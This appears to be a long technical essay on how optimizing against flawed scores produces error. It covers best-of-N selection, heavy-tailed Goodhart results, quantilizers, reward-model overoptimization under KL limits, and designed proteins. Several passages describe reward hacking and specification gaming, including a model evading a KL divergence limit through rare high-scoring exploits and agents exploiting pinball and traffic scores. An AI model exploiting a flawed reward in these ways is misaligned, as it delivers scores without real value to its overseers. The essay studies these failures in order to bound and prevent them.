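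| Candidates | Expected value | Expected error | Chance of being worse than the average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.34 | about 2% |
| 100 | 2.24 | 0.56 | about 0.002% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 1.09 | close to zero |

Both quantities grow slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-N, gives the standard result that $M_N$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Going from 100 candidates to a million takes 10,000 times as much searching but doesn't quite double $M_N$.

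Unlike average error, the chance of a bad outcome (last column) falls quickly as the search gets stronger, because the gain in value soon outweighs the uncertainty about it. So even the model most favorable to the proportionality claim supports it only for average error, which is one of three measures of specification risk.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the gap between a selected option's score and its value the *optimizer's curse*, after the paper *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, expects on average to gain 0.85, and gains nothing. With 30 such options, the average overestimate would be about 2.04. Selection alone produces the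 overestimate, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose error was positive.

The disappointment is smaller if the options' true values differ. In Smith and Winkler's corrected simulation results (2007), if the true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time. If they are 3 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98 percent of the time.

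The same holds in the normal model. If the standard deviation of value doubles to 2 while that of error stays at 0.5, the expected value of the best of 100 candidates rises from 2.24 to 4.87, and its expected error falls from 0.56 to 0.30. An optimizer can therefore be more useful and make smaller errors in a field with more to discover, so usefulness and error don't always rise together across tasks.

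Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with the analyst's prior knowledge of how much such options usually vary. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, this means multiplying every score by 0.8. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected score of 2.80, which the adjustment lowers to 2.24, its expected true value. This brings the average error to zero, but the optimizer still picks the same solution.

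Average specification error in this model therefore measures how disappointed the designers will be. They can remove it by expecting less, but they will still lose some value from ranking the candidates imperfectly. With a perfect score, the best of 100 would have been worth 2.51, so using the flawed score loses about a tenth of the possible gain.

The correction requires reliable estimates of how much value and error vary. Designers can make these estimates for familiar solutions by comparing scores with results, but they have few or no results for a new kind of solution.

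### Heavy and light tails

Normal distributions make extreme values very rare. Fewer than 1 percent of draws at least four standard deviations above average reach five. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain that a high score therefore usually contains both value and error. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to consist of 3 units of each as of 6 units of one and none of the other.

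Now suppose that large values become rare more slowly, with a probability proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$. Six units of one and none of the other is then nearly three times as likely as an even split. High scores now consist almost entirely of value or almost entirely of error, depending on which produces extremes more readily. The shift from even to lopsided splits occurs at distributions whose probabilities fall exponentially, like $e^{-x}$. Distributions that fall more slowly than any exponential are *heavy-tailed*.

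Thomas and Kwa prove two results for independent value and error. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of value, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings the expected value back to that of a random candidate. If the error has a tail lighter than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. The first result also holds with value and error swapped, so if value has the sufficiently heavier tail, the expected error eventually returns to that of a random candidate.

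Suppose value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of an error greater than $x$ is $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1. The highest-scoring of a million candidates then has an expected score of roughly 135, of which only about 0.04 is value. If value and error swap distributions, the highest-scoring candidate has, on average, a value of roughly 135 and an error of about 0.04. The ratio of error to value differs between the two cases by a factor of more than ten million, even though the optimizer and the number of candidates are the same.

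El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculated how the expected true value changes as selection strengthens toward the limit, assuming true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With an error that falls off exponentially, the expected value rises to a plateau and stays there. With a power-law error, like the $1/x^3$ above, it rises, then drops sharply and returns to 0.5, the average without selection.

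They also give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be in the power-law case. If the correlation between score and value is $\rho$, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ may be counterproductive. This limit is about half the candidates for a correlation of 0.9 and about 14 percent for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit doesn't apply to every power-law distribution of value, because in another of their examples value also follows a power law, with a lighter tail than the error, and the harm begins only when selection is far stricter.

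A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's essay objected to calling the return to average "catastrophic", since it only takes the designers back to where they started. Thomas and Kwa replied that a random plan from a very capable machine might itself be disastrous. Whether it would be depends on the candidates before selection, which the theorem doesn't cover. As long as value and error are independent, selecting for a high score can't make the expected value lower than that of a random candidate. For any given error, a score above some threshold requires the value to be above some level, which can't lower the average value. This remains true after averaging over all possible errors.

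### When error depends on value

That guarantee disappears once error depends on value. The dependence can be harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analysed the case in which value and error are jointly normal but correlated. If their variances are $a$ and $b$ and their covariance is $c$, value makes up a share of

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

of a high score. They assume that value varies more than error. The share still doesn't depend on how hard the optimizer searches, so a fixed ratio doesn't strictly require independence, but the ratio may be very different. With variances of 1 and 0.25, the share is 80 percent if the covariance is zero, about 71 percent if it is 0.25, and 100 percent if it is −0.25. In the last case the average error of the selected solution is zero.

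In the discussion of the 2023 essay, Kwa gives a less reassuring example. Value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for candidates whose value is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The specification therefore scores the best candidates without error, yet the expected value of the selected solution goes to zero as the threshold rises. This is because a high score, say 10, is almost impossible for a candidate without error, so nearly all the candidates that reach it are mediocre ones with a large error. If every candidate had the larger error, so that error was independent of value, the expected value would grow without limit.

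The outcome can also be much worse than random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of value, but have heavier tails for worse solutions. Selecting harder then drives the expected value down without limit. Outcomes can be worse than random without heavy-tailed errors too. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that with normal errors and a bounded range of value, selection eventually settles on the level of value with the most variable errors, so if errors vary most among the worst solutions, the optimizer ends up selecting those.

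*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes the same effect for answers that are either right or wrong, as a competition between the upper tails of the two groups' scores. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. The right answers score 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong ones score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. About 70 percent of the answers that score above 3 are right, but only about 2 percent of those that score above 6 are. A team that checked the score on typical answers would find that it usually ranked right answers above wrong ones, but best-of-N rarely returns a typical answer. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 percent of the model's score distribution nearly half the time.

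Value and error are unlikely to be independent in most real tasks. Thomas and Kwa expect independence to fail because more complicated plans are likely to have larger effects on the world and are also harder to evaluate, so both value and error vary more among them. Another commenter on their essay added that a score may lose its relation to value outside the situations people chose it for. For instance, a skilled judge can assess an ordinary research proposal but can be fooled by one that contains clever enough manipulation. In the designers' favour, Thomas and Kwa note that really good solutions are sometimes easier to evaluate, as when they include a formal proof.

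A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how such a dependence might arise without anyone planning it. An algorithm recommends content to a user, then adjusts its next recommendation in the direction the user requests. The user's stated preference gradually shifts towards whatever they have already seen. The designers choose how strongly the algorithm responds to feedback, using a measure that underestimates this shift. Over 100,000 random settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. But the setting with the highest score, 61,099, gave a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best available setting gave 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider this compelling evidence about what happens in practice, since they built the example themselves.

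Evidence from real systems is more encouraging, though limited. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined two reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate a text. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normal, and a search for texts with extreme scores found only modest scores. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) had found that optimizing hard against small reward models lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and value are dependent, since independent errors with light tails would not have that effect.

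Gui and colleagues tested directly for this problem in best-of-N. They generated 32 answers to each question with four language models, on five tasks where a program can check correctness. Choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger pool rarely made the results worse, and all the exceptions were in code generation. In a separate test, they generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and gave one reward model only the answers. Accuracy was highest with four candidates and about six percentage points lower with 256. When they included the questions, they found no statistically reliable decline. Neither test used more than 256 answers per question, so they could not have detected a decline that begins with larger pools.

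### Searching harder and loosening a restriction

The calculations so far keep the kinds of candidate fixed and change only how many the optimizer draws. Loosening a restriction lets in new kinds of candidate, whose value and error may vary by different amounts. The proportionality claim is about loosening restrictions, so a fixed ratio in the normal model doesn't establish it.

Suppose people have tested the specification thoroughly on familiar solutions, where value has a standard deviation of 1 and error only 0.1. In the unfamiliar region, both have a standard deviation of 2. The optimizer draws 1,000 candidates in either region, and value and error are independent and normally distributed. The table includes two variations on the unfamiliar region, one with an exact verifier, which removes the error, and one where the standard deviation of value is still 1.

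| Region | Standard deviation of value | Standard deviation of error | Expected value | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 0.1 | 3.23 | 0.03 |
| Unfamiliar | 2 | 2 | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Unfamiliar, with an exact verifier | 2 | 0 | 6.48 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, with less to find | 1 | 2 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

Searching harder within the familiar region adds 0.01 units of error per unit of value. Moving to the unfamiliar region adds 1.36 units of value and 4.55 of error, or more than three units of error per unit of value. The result is also less dependable, since in about 18 percent of runs the selected solution would be worth less than 3.23, the average result from the familiar region.

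With an exact verifier, the same move doubles the value and removes the little error there was. In the last row, it cuts the value by more than half and makes the error far larger. No single ratio fits all three moves. The effect of loosening the restriction depends on how much value there is to find in the new region and how well the specification works there, and one can't be inferred from the other.

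The last row also shows how restricting an optimizer to the familiar region can make it more useful. An optimizer that drew 1,000 candidates from each region and picked the highest score would nearly always choose from the unfamiliar region, where the expected top score is 7.25, compared with 3.26 in the familiar one. Its choice would then have an expected value of about 1.45, instead of the 3.23 it would get from the familiar region. Smith and Winkler's correction would prevent this by multiplying the unfamiliar scores by 0.2 and the familiar ones by 0.99, but designers who underestimated the error in the unfamiliar region would still make the wrong choice.

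Searching longer can sometimes replace loosening the restriction. In the familiar region, the optimizer would reach an expected value of 4.58 after nearly 300,000 draws, with an expected error of about 0.05. Designers might well find it worth paying for 300 times as much computing to avoid the larger error that comes with a looser restriction. But this works only because a normal distribution has no upper limit. A familiar region may contain nothing that good. For gravitational-wave detectors, even a carefully retuned version of the known layout fell well short of the best new designs.

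### Rare disasters

In the normal model, a high score is always some evidence of high value. This is no longer true when a rare kind of solution scores very well but is very bad. The more candidates an optimizer examines, the more likely it is to find such a solution.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | How often the model produces it | True acceptability | Score |
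|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score ranks the two common outputs correctly and is positively correlated with acceptability overall, but the worst output scores highest. Under best-of-N selection, average acceptability rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four or five, because the optimizer usually finds the first output. From 19 draws on, the average is lower than with a single draw, and with 100 it is down to 0.47.

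A rarer and more damaging flaw takes longer to appear. This example uses the earlier model, with standard deviations of 1 for value and 0.5 for error, but now one candidate in a million is a disaster that outscores every ordinary solution. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each disaster has an intended value of −1,000.

| Candidates | Expected value without disasters | Chance of selecting a disaster | Expected value with disasters |
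|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.24 | 0.01% | 2.14 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 0.1% | 1.90 |
| 100,000 | 3.92 | 9.5% | −92 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 63% | −630 |

As the number of candidates rises from 1,000 to a million, the ordinary value grows by half, while the chance of selecting a disaster becomes more than 600 times as high. This is because the best ordinary value depends roughly on the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, whereas the chance of drawing at least one disaster is at first proportional to that number. Counting both, the optimizer does best by stopping at about 300 candidates. That figure depends entirely on the invented frequency and damage of disasters, and designers would not normally know the real values.

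This example breaks two assumptions of the normal model. The error of a disaster is far larger than a normal distribution would allow, and it occurs only in solutions with terrible value, so error and value are not independent. Heavy-tailed errors that were independent of value would at worst have brought the average back to zero. The dependence makes the result much worse than a random draw.

The example also assumes that each candidate is drawn independently. A system such as AlphaEvolve builds new candidates from its highest-scoring earlier ones, so if a candidate contains a small part of an exploit and scores well for it, the search will produce more like it. One disaster in a million random candidates could then become one in a few thousand, or the search might settle on ordinary solutions and never reach a disaster. The rate of disasters among random candidates is therefore a poor guide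 to how often such a search will produce them.

Testing doesn't help much either. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw affecting a fraction $\delta$ of candidates has almost no effect on best-of-N until the number of candidates approaches $1/\delta$. They advise against extrapolating improvement beyond the largest pool tested. In the example, a team that tried one pool of 1,000 candidates would almost certainly see only steady improvement as the pool grew.

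If the team wants to search a million candidates with only a 0.1 percent chance of selecting a disaster, disasters can be no more common than about one in a billion. To show this by random testing with 95 percent confidence, the team would have to test about three billion candidates and find no disasters. The testers would also have to be able to recognise a disaster despite its excellent score.

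## What happens as an optimizer moves away from known behaviour

Designers can rarely test billions of candidates, but they often have a range of behaviour they already trust, such as records of how people do a job or the ordinary answers of a language model. A *base distribution* describes this range and how often each kind of behaviour occurs in it. Designers can restrict an optimizer by limiting how far it may depart from the base distribution. Unlike a whitelist, this limit can be adjusted gradually, from pure imitation to unrestricted optimization. If the proportionality claim is right, risk should rise in step with usefulness as designers loosen the limit.

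### Quantilizers

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which has a simple setting for how far it moves away from known behaviour. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, summarises the idea. A quantilizer ranks the actions in the base distribution by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random, favouring actions that are more common in the base distribution. If a person has 100 equally common ways of doing a task, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks at random among the ten that score highest. With $q = 1$ it imitates the person, and as $q$ shrinks its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that the person ever takes.

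The attraction of this rule is a guarantee that takes only a few lines to prove. Let $D(a)$ be how often action $a$ occurs in the base distribution, and let $c(a)$, which is never negative, be a cost that the score leaves out. The quantilizer picks an action in the top fraction with probability $D(a)/q$, or less if the action lies on the boundary, and never picks any other action. Its probabilities $Q(a)$ therefore never exceed $D(a)/q$, so

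$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the average cost of ordinary behaviour. Designers only need a reason to think that this average is low, and they can apply the bound without knowing which actions are costly or why.

Suppose one ordinary action in a thousand causes an accident with a harm of 1, so the expected harm of an ordinary action is 0.001. The table shows how much expected harm the guarantee allows, and how much the score improves if scores in the base distribution are normally distributed.

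| $q$ | Most that any action's frequency can rise | Average score, in standard deviations above the base average | Upper limit on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no change | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 2.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 3.37 | 1 |

At $q = 0.001$ the guarantee is worthless, because it allows an accident every time. The score less than doubles between the second row and the last, while the limit on cost rises a hundredfold.

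This is an upper limit, though, and the real cost may be far lower. The quantilizer reaches the limit only if every harmful action is in the top fraction. If cost is unrelated to score, the expected cost stays at 0.001 for any $q$, and if careless actions tend to score badly, it falls below 0.001. The table shows only that designers can guarantee less about a more useful quantilizer, not that such a quantilizer is more dangerous.

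The cap on frequency also applies to good solutions. If one plan in a billion in the base distribution is a brilliant new design, a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ picks it at most once in a million runs on average. If the base distribution doesn't contain the design, the quantilizer never picks it. Designers could start from a broader base distribution, such as random combinations of known parts, but they would lose their reason for thinking that its plans do little harm on average. MIRI lists the choice of base distribution as one of the method's weak points.

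### Where the guarantee stops

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's results and examines their assumptions. One result is that if a strategy ever takes an action with zero probability under the base distribution, that distribution places no limit on the strategy's hidden cost. This is a problem for methods that add to the score a bonus for resembling human behaviour and then pick the single best action, because when actions vary continuously, any exact action has a base probability of zero.

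The proof above also requires that hidden costs are never negative, so nothing the score leaves out can make an action better. Suppose the score leaves out something that makes half of all ordinary actions better by 10 and the other half worse by 10. The average hidden cost is zero, so ordinary behaviour looks safe, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ might pick only from the bad half and lose 10 every time. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden costs can both be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If hidden costs have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either pure imitation or full optimization gives the best guarantee, and no setting in between does better.

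The guarantee also covers only one choice at a time. If a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ makes ten choices in a row, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as common as it was in the behaviour the quantilizer samples from. Individually ordinary steps could then add up to something no person would do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but relies on the assumption that the costs are independent.

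Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. One score rewarded a car between two hills for being far to the right, although the goal was to reach the finish line. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forwards. The third was the ordinary score in a pinball game, where a player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Carey trained the quantilizers on the highest-scoring games from 901, 3,835 and 380 human demonstrations respectively.

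Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with pure imitation, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ was much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. Taylor's guarantee applied only to pinball. A likely difficulty is that the top 1 percent of 380 games leaves only about four games to learn from. Carey notes that the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, whereas these were approximations that learned from a limited sample.

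According to MIRI, Taylor thought designers might be able to get disproportionate benefits from a quantilizer by requiring it to have a low impact only in a restricted domain. That would directly contradict the proportionality claim, but it was a suggestion and not an experimental result.

### Optimizing against a learned judge

Developers of language models use a different dial. They train a reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, and then optimize the language model to get high scores from it. To stop the language model from drifting too far, they often limit the KL divergence between the new model $P$ and the original model $Q$:

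$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability of giving an answer and the original's, averaged over the new model's answers. A quantilizer picks each of its permitted actions $1/q$ times as often as the original distribution does, so its divergence is $\log(1/q)$, or 2.3 nats when $q$ is 0.1.

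Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this distance grows. Their GPT-3-generation models are now of historical interest, but later researchers still use the experimental design. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The small models' scores served as the specification, and the gold model's score as the intended value. They then optimized a language model against the small models, using either best-of-$n$ selection or reinforcement learning.

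The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's flaws eat into the improvement. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, which is at

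$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} \quad\text{for best-of-}n, \qquad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} \quad\text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

Under these formulas, the gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then held in a run with up to 60,000. They admit that the reinforcement learning formula is probably wrong very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

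An invented example shows what the best-of-$n$ curve implies for the proportionality claim. It sets $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.2, and assumes that the small model's score rises in a straight line with $d$, although Gao and colleagues found that score harder to model in their experiment. The number of answers in each row, $n$, is calculated from the formula for best-of-$n$ divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

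| Answers compared | $d$ | Score | True value | Specification error | Error per unit of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| about 150 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| about 1,400 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The error added per unit of value starts small and grows as the search continues. After about 1,400 answers, further searching adds error and reduces value. The last row has the same true value as the second, so stopping at 150 answers would give the same value with less than half the error.

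Gao and colleagues suggest that two processes are involved. The first is the selection of lucky errors, as in the normal model of the previous section, which adds error in proportion to the score and can't make quality fall by itself. They attribute the fall mainly to the second process, in which answers differ too much from the ones the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

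In the experiments, $\beta$ fell steadily as the reward model grew, so a larger reward model allowed more optimization before quality declined. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. When a 6-billion-parameter language model replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter one, quality peaked at almost the same distance, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

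KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning increased it far more than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement, and eventually reached a higher peak. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting quality, while a small change in the right place can matter a great deal. Penalising divergence during training did not improve quality at a given divergence. It only made the model stop diverging sooner, although Gao and colleagues think this result might depend on the training settings.

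*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported the same curve for methods that train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization therefore occurred even without a separate reward model. As in the earlier experiments, however, another model stood in for people, so the results don't capture any errors that people and that model don't share.

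### Why a limit on KL divergence can fail

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a very rare kind of answer becomes much more common. With the heavy-tailed error from the previous section, the chance of an error greater than $x$ is $1/x^3$, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. If a new model gives such answers one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before, its expected score rises by about 15, but its KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats. Errors above a million are even rarer, occurring once in $10^{18}$ answers, and raising their frequency to one in 100,000 increases the expected score by the same amount with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats.

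Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any target score within any KL limit, however strict, without being more useful than the original model. If errors are light-tailed, a strict limit prevents this because it caps the average score. For a normally distributed score, a limit of 0.15 nats allows the average to rise by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed value. A model that has reached that value can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can offset the added divergence by giving up some quality in its ordinary answers. In the reward model that they searched for high-scoring texts, however, the gain would have been too small to justify the divergence.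 Giving the best text they found 1 percent of the time would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

One remedy is to cap the reward so that no single answer can be worth an enormous amount, but the cap can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. With a capped reward, the agent has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

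A quantilizer blocks the trick differently, by separately limiting how much more frequent each action can become. With $q = 0.1$, it can raise the frequency of a one-in-a-billion answer to at most one in 100 million, however high the answer scores. The model in the example raised that frequency by a factor of ten million.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence, a measure between these two. It averages the frequency ratio itself instead of the ratio's logarithm, so large changes in rare behaviour count for much more. For the two models above, which had KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003, the $\chi^2$ divergences are about 100,000 and 100 million. The paper applies the measure to the situations an agent ends up in as well as the actions it chooses. In one of its simulations, an agent that exploited a flawed traffic score stopped cars indefinitely on an on-ramp,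 which human drivers hardly ever do.

The paper's main theorem gives a lower limit on the true improvement. Let $r$ be the correlation between the score and true value in the base distribution, and let $G_U$ and $G_V$ be the improvements in score and true value, each in standard deviations. Then

$$G_V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(G_U - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The theorem's reasoning splits the score into a part that follows true value and a part that doesn't. Moving a distance $\chi^2$ from the base distribution can raise the second part by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. For a quantilizer, $\chi^2$ is $1/q - 1$. The table applies the theorem to a quantilizer whose score is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.9 with true value. The last column gives the average improvement in true value if true value is also normally distributed.

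| $q$ | Improvement in score | Guaranteed true improvement | True improvement in the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −1.86 | 2.40 |

The guarantee is strongest near $q = 0.2$ and disappears before $q$ reaches 0.01, although true value keeps improving in the normal model. Designers who want a guarantee must therefore stop much earlier than those willing to assume normal errors. With a correlation of 0.99, the guarantee would be strongest near $q = 0.03$ and more than twice as large. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes how the method applies this in training, with a penalty for departing from the base distribution that is proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The agent therefore has to stay closer to known behaviour when the score is less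 correlated with true value.

### Moving the turning point

The previous section showed how rare errors can spoil best-of-$n$. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 3 in every 1,000, and the reward model is accurate on everything else. The model could overrate this kind by 18 times its root-mean-square error across all answers, and a sample of 1,000 answers will include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a similar construction to prove that the loss from best-of-$n$ can be at least about $0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, where $\varepsilon$ measures the reward model's error. The possible loss therefore grows with $\sqrt{n}$, while the benefit in the normal model grows only with $\sqrt{\log n}$. The proof deliberately constructs a worst case, so it doesn't predict how an ordinary reward model will behave.

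The formula suggests that improving the reward model should allow a longer search, and more human comparisons are one way of improving it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much they help. In their model, the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. An answer that appears in no comparison looks merely average, and $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers, so the data only help in choosing among those. With a KL limit of $K$, the improvement in true value is at most

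$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. If $K$ is much smaller than the logarithm, the developers are wasting data. If it is much larger, they are letting the model move further than the data can guide it.

By this formula, 500 times as many comparisons justifies only about 6 more nats of divergence. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a design like Gao and colleagues', using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found the best true score each could reach with up to 8,192 answers. For their smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm of $M$ accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in that score. The logarithm alone accounted for 99.0 percent, so this test doesn't distinguish between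 them. Growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the comparisons.

Collecting the comparisons in stages should help more than collecting them all at the start, because people can then judge the kinds of answers that the model has begun to give. Gao and colleagues worked out the effect for reinforcement learning. If developers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps and train a fresh reward model before each one, the final quality is

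$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

If developers optimize in $k$ steps, with a fresh reward model for each, the formula moves the peak from $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ to $k$ times that distance and makes the quality there $k$ times as high. Developers can get this benefit without ever passing the point where quality starts to fall. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up, which can't stay true forever. But the result shows that the turning point depends on what people have already checked.

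### Designed proteins

Biologists face the same choice when they use machine learning to design proteins, and they can test in a laboratory whether an unfamiliar design works. In *Is novelty predictable?*, Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) explain that designers must go beyond a model's training data to find anything new, but will probably get useless designs if they trust the model too far from that data. They see the task as controlling the risk of failure, since nobody can eliminate it.

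Much of the evidence comes from adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. Each virus has a protein shell, or *capsid*, that has to assemble correctly and enclose the viral DNA. In an influential 2021 study, Bryant and colleagues used machine learning to design new capsids for one of these viruses, AAV2.

*Unsupervised modeling of mutational landscapes of adeno-associated viruses viability* describes how an experiment of this kind works. Researchers make DNA for many versions of the capsid, all differing within a stretch of 28 amino acids, the units that make up a protein. They count how often each version occurs in the DNA, put the DNA into cells, and count again in the viruses the cells produce. Versions that can't form a working shell become rare or disappear. There are about $3 \times 10^{36}$ ways to fill 28 positions with the 20 standard amino acids,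 so a laboratory can test only a tiny fraction of them.

The chance of failure would rise quickly with distance if every change carried a separate risk. If each change had a 90 percent chance of being harmless, a capsid with 5 changes would work 59 percent of the time, and one with 28 changes only 5 percent of the time. But some changes compensate for others, and a model that learns which ones go together can find working capsids more often than this. The review *Fantastic AAV Gene Therapy Vectors and How to Find Them* reports that Sinai and colleagues, who followed up the 2021 study, could predict working capsids up to 28 mutations away from the natural virus.

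The number of mutations may exaggerate how unfamiliar these capsids were. Sinai and colleagues trained their models on related natural viruses and on altered capsids that had already worked, so a design far from AAV2 could still be close to something in the training data. The risk also depends on where the mutations are. The same review describes a model that used the protein's three-dimensional structure to pick out 74 positions likely to tolerate change, and its choices mostly matched existing measurements. A designer who changed only those positions could go further from the natural protein at the same risk than one who changed positions at random.

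Another review, *Base and Prime Editing for Inherited Retinal Diseases*, mentions a deep-learning analysis of more than 200,000 AAV2 variants that predicted over 110,000 productive capsids. That is roughly 55 percent, a high share for artificial proteins, but it doesn't show how the failure rate changes with distance from the natural virus. The success rate could be the same at every distance, or it could be nearly 100 percent close to the natural virus and much lower far from it. Only the second pattern would mean that novelty itself made the capsids more likely to fail.

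Even a high failure rate might be acceptable here, because a capsid that fails to assemble only wastes a place in a very large test. In terms of the three measures of specification risk, the chance of a bad result may be high while expected harm stays low. A capsid that passes is the greater danger, because the test shows that a shell can form and carry DNA, but not that it will deliver a gene to the right cells or be safe in a patient. Some researchers have therefore added more of what they want to the specification. According to the same review, a method called Fit4Function selects for both ease of manufacture and delivery into cells, and has produced capsids up to 1,000 times better at getting genes into human liver cells.

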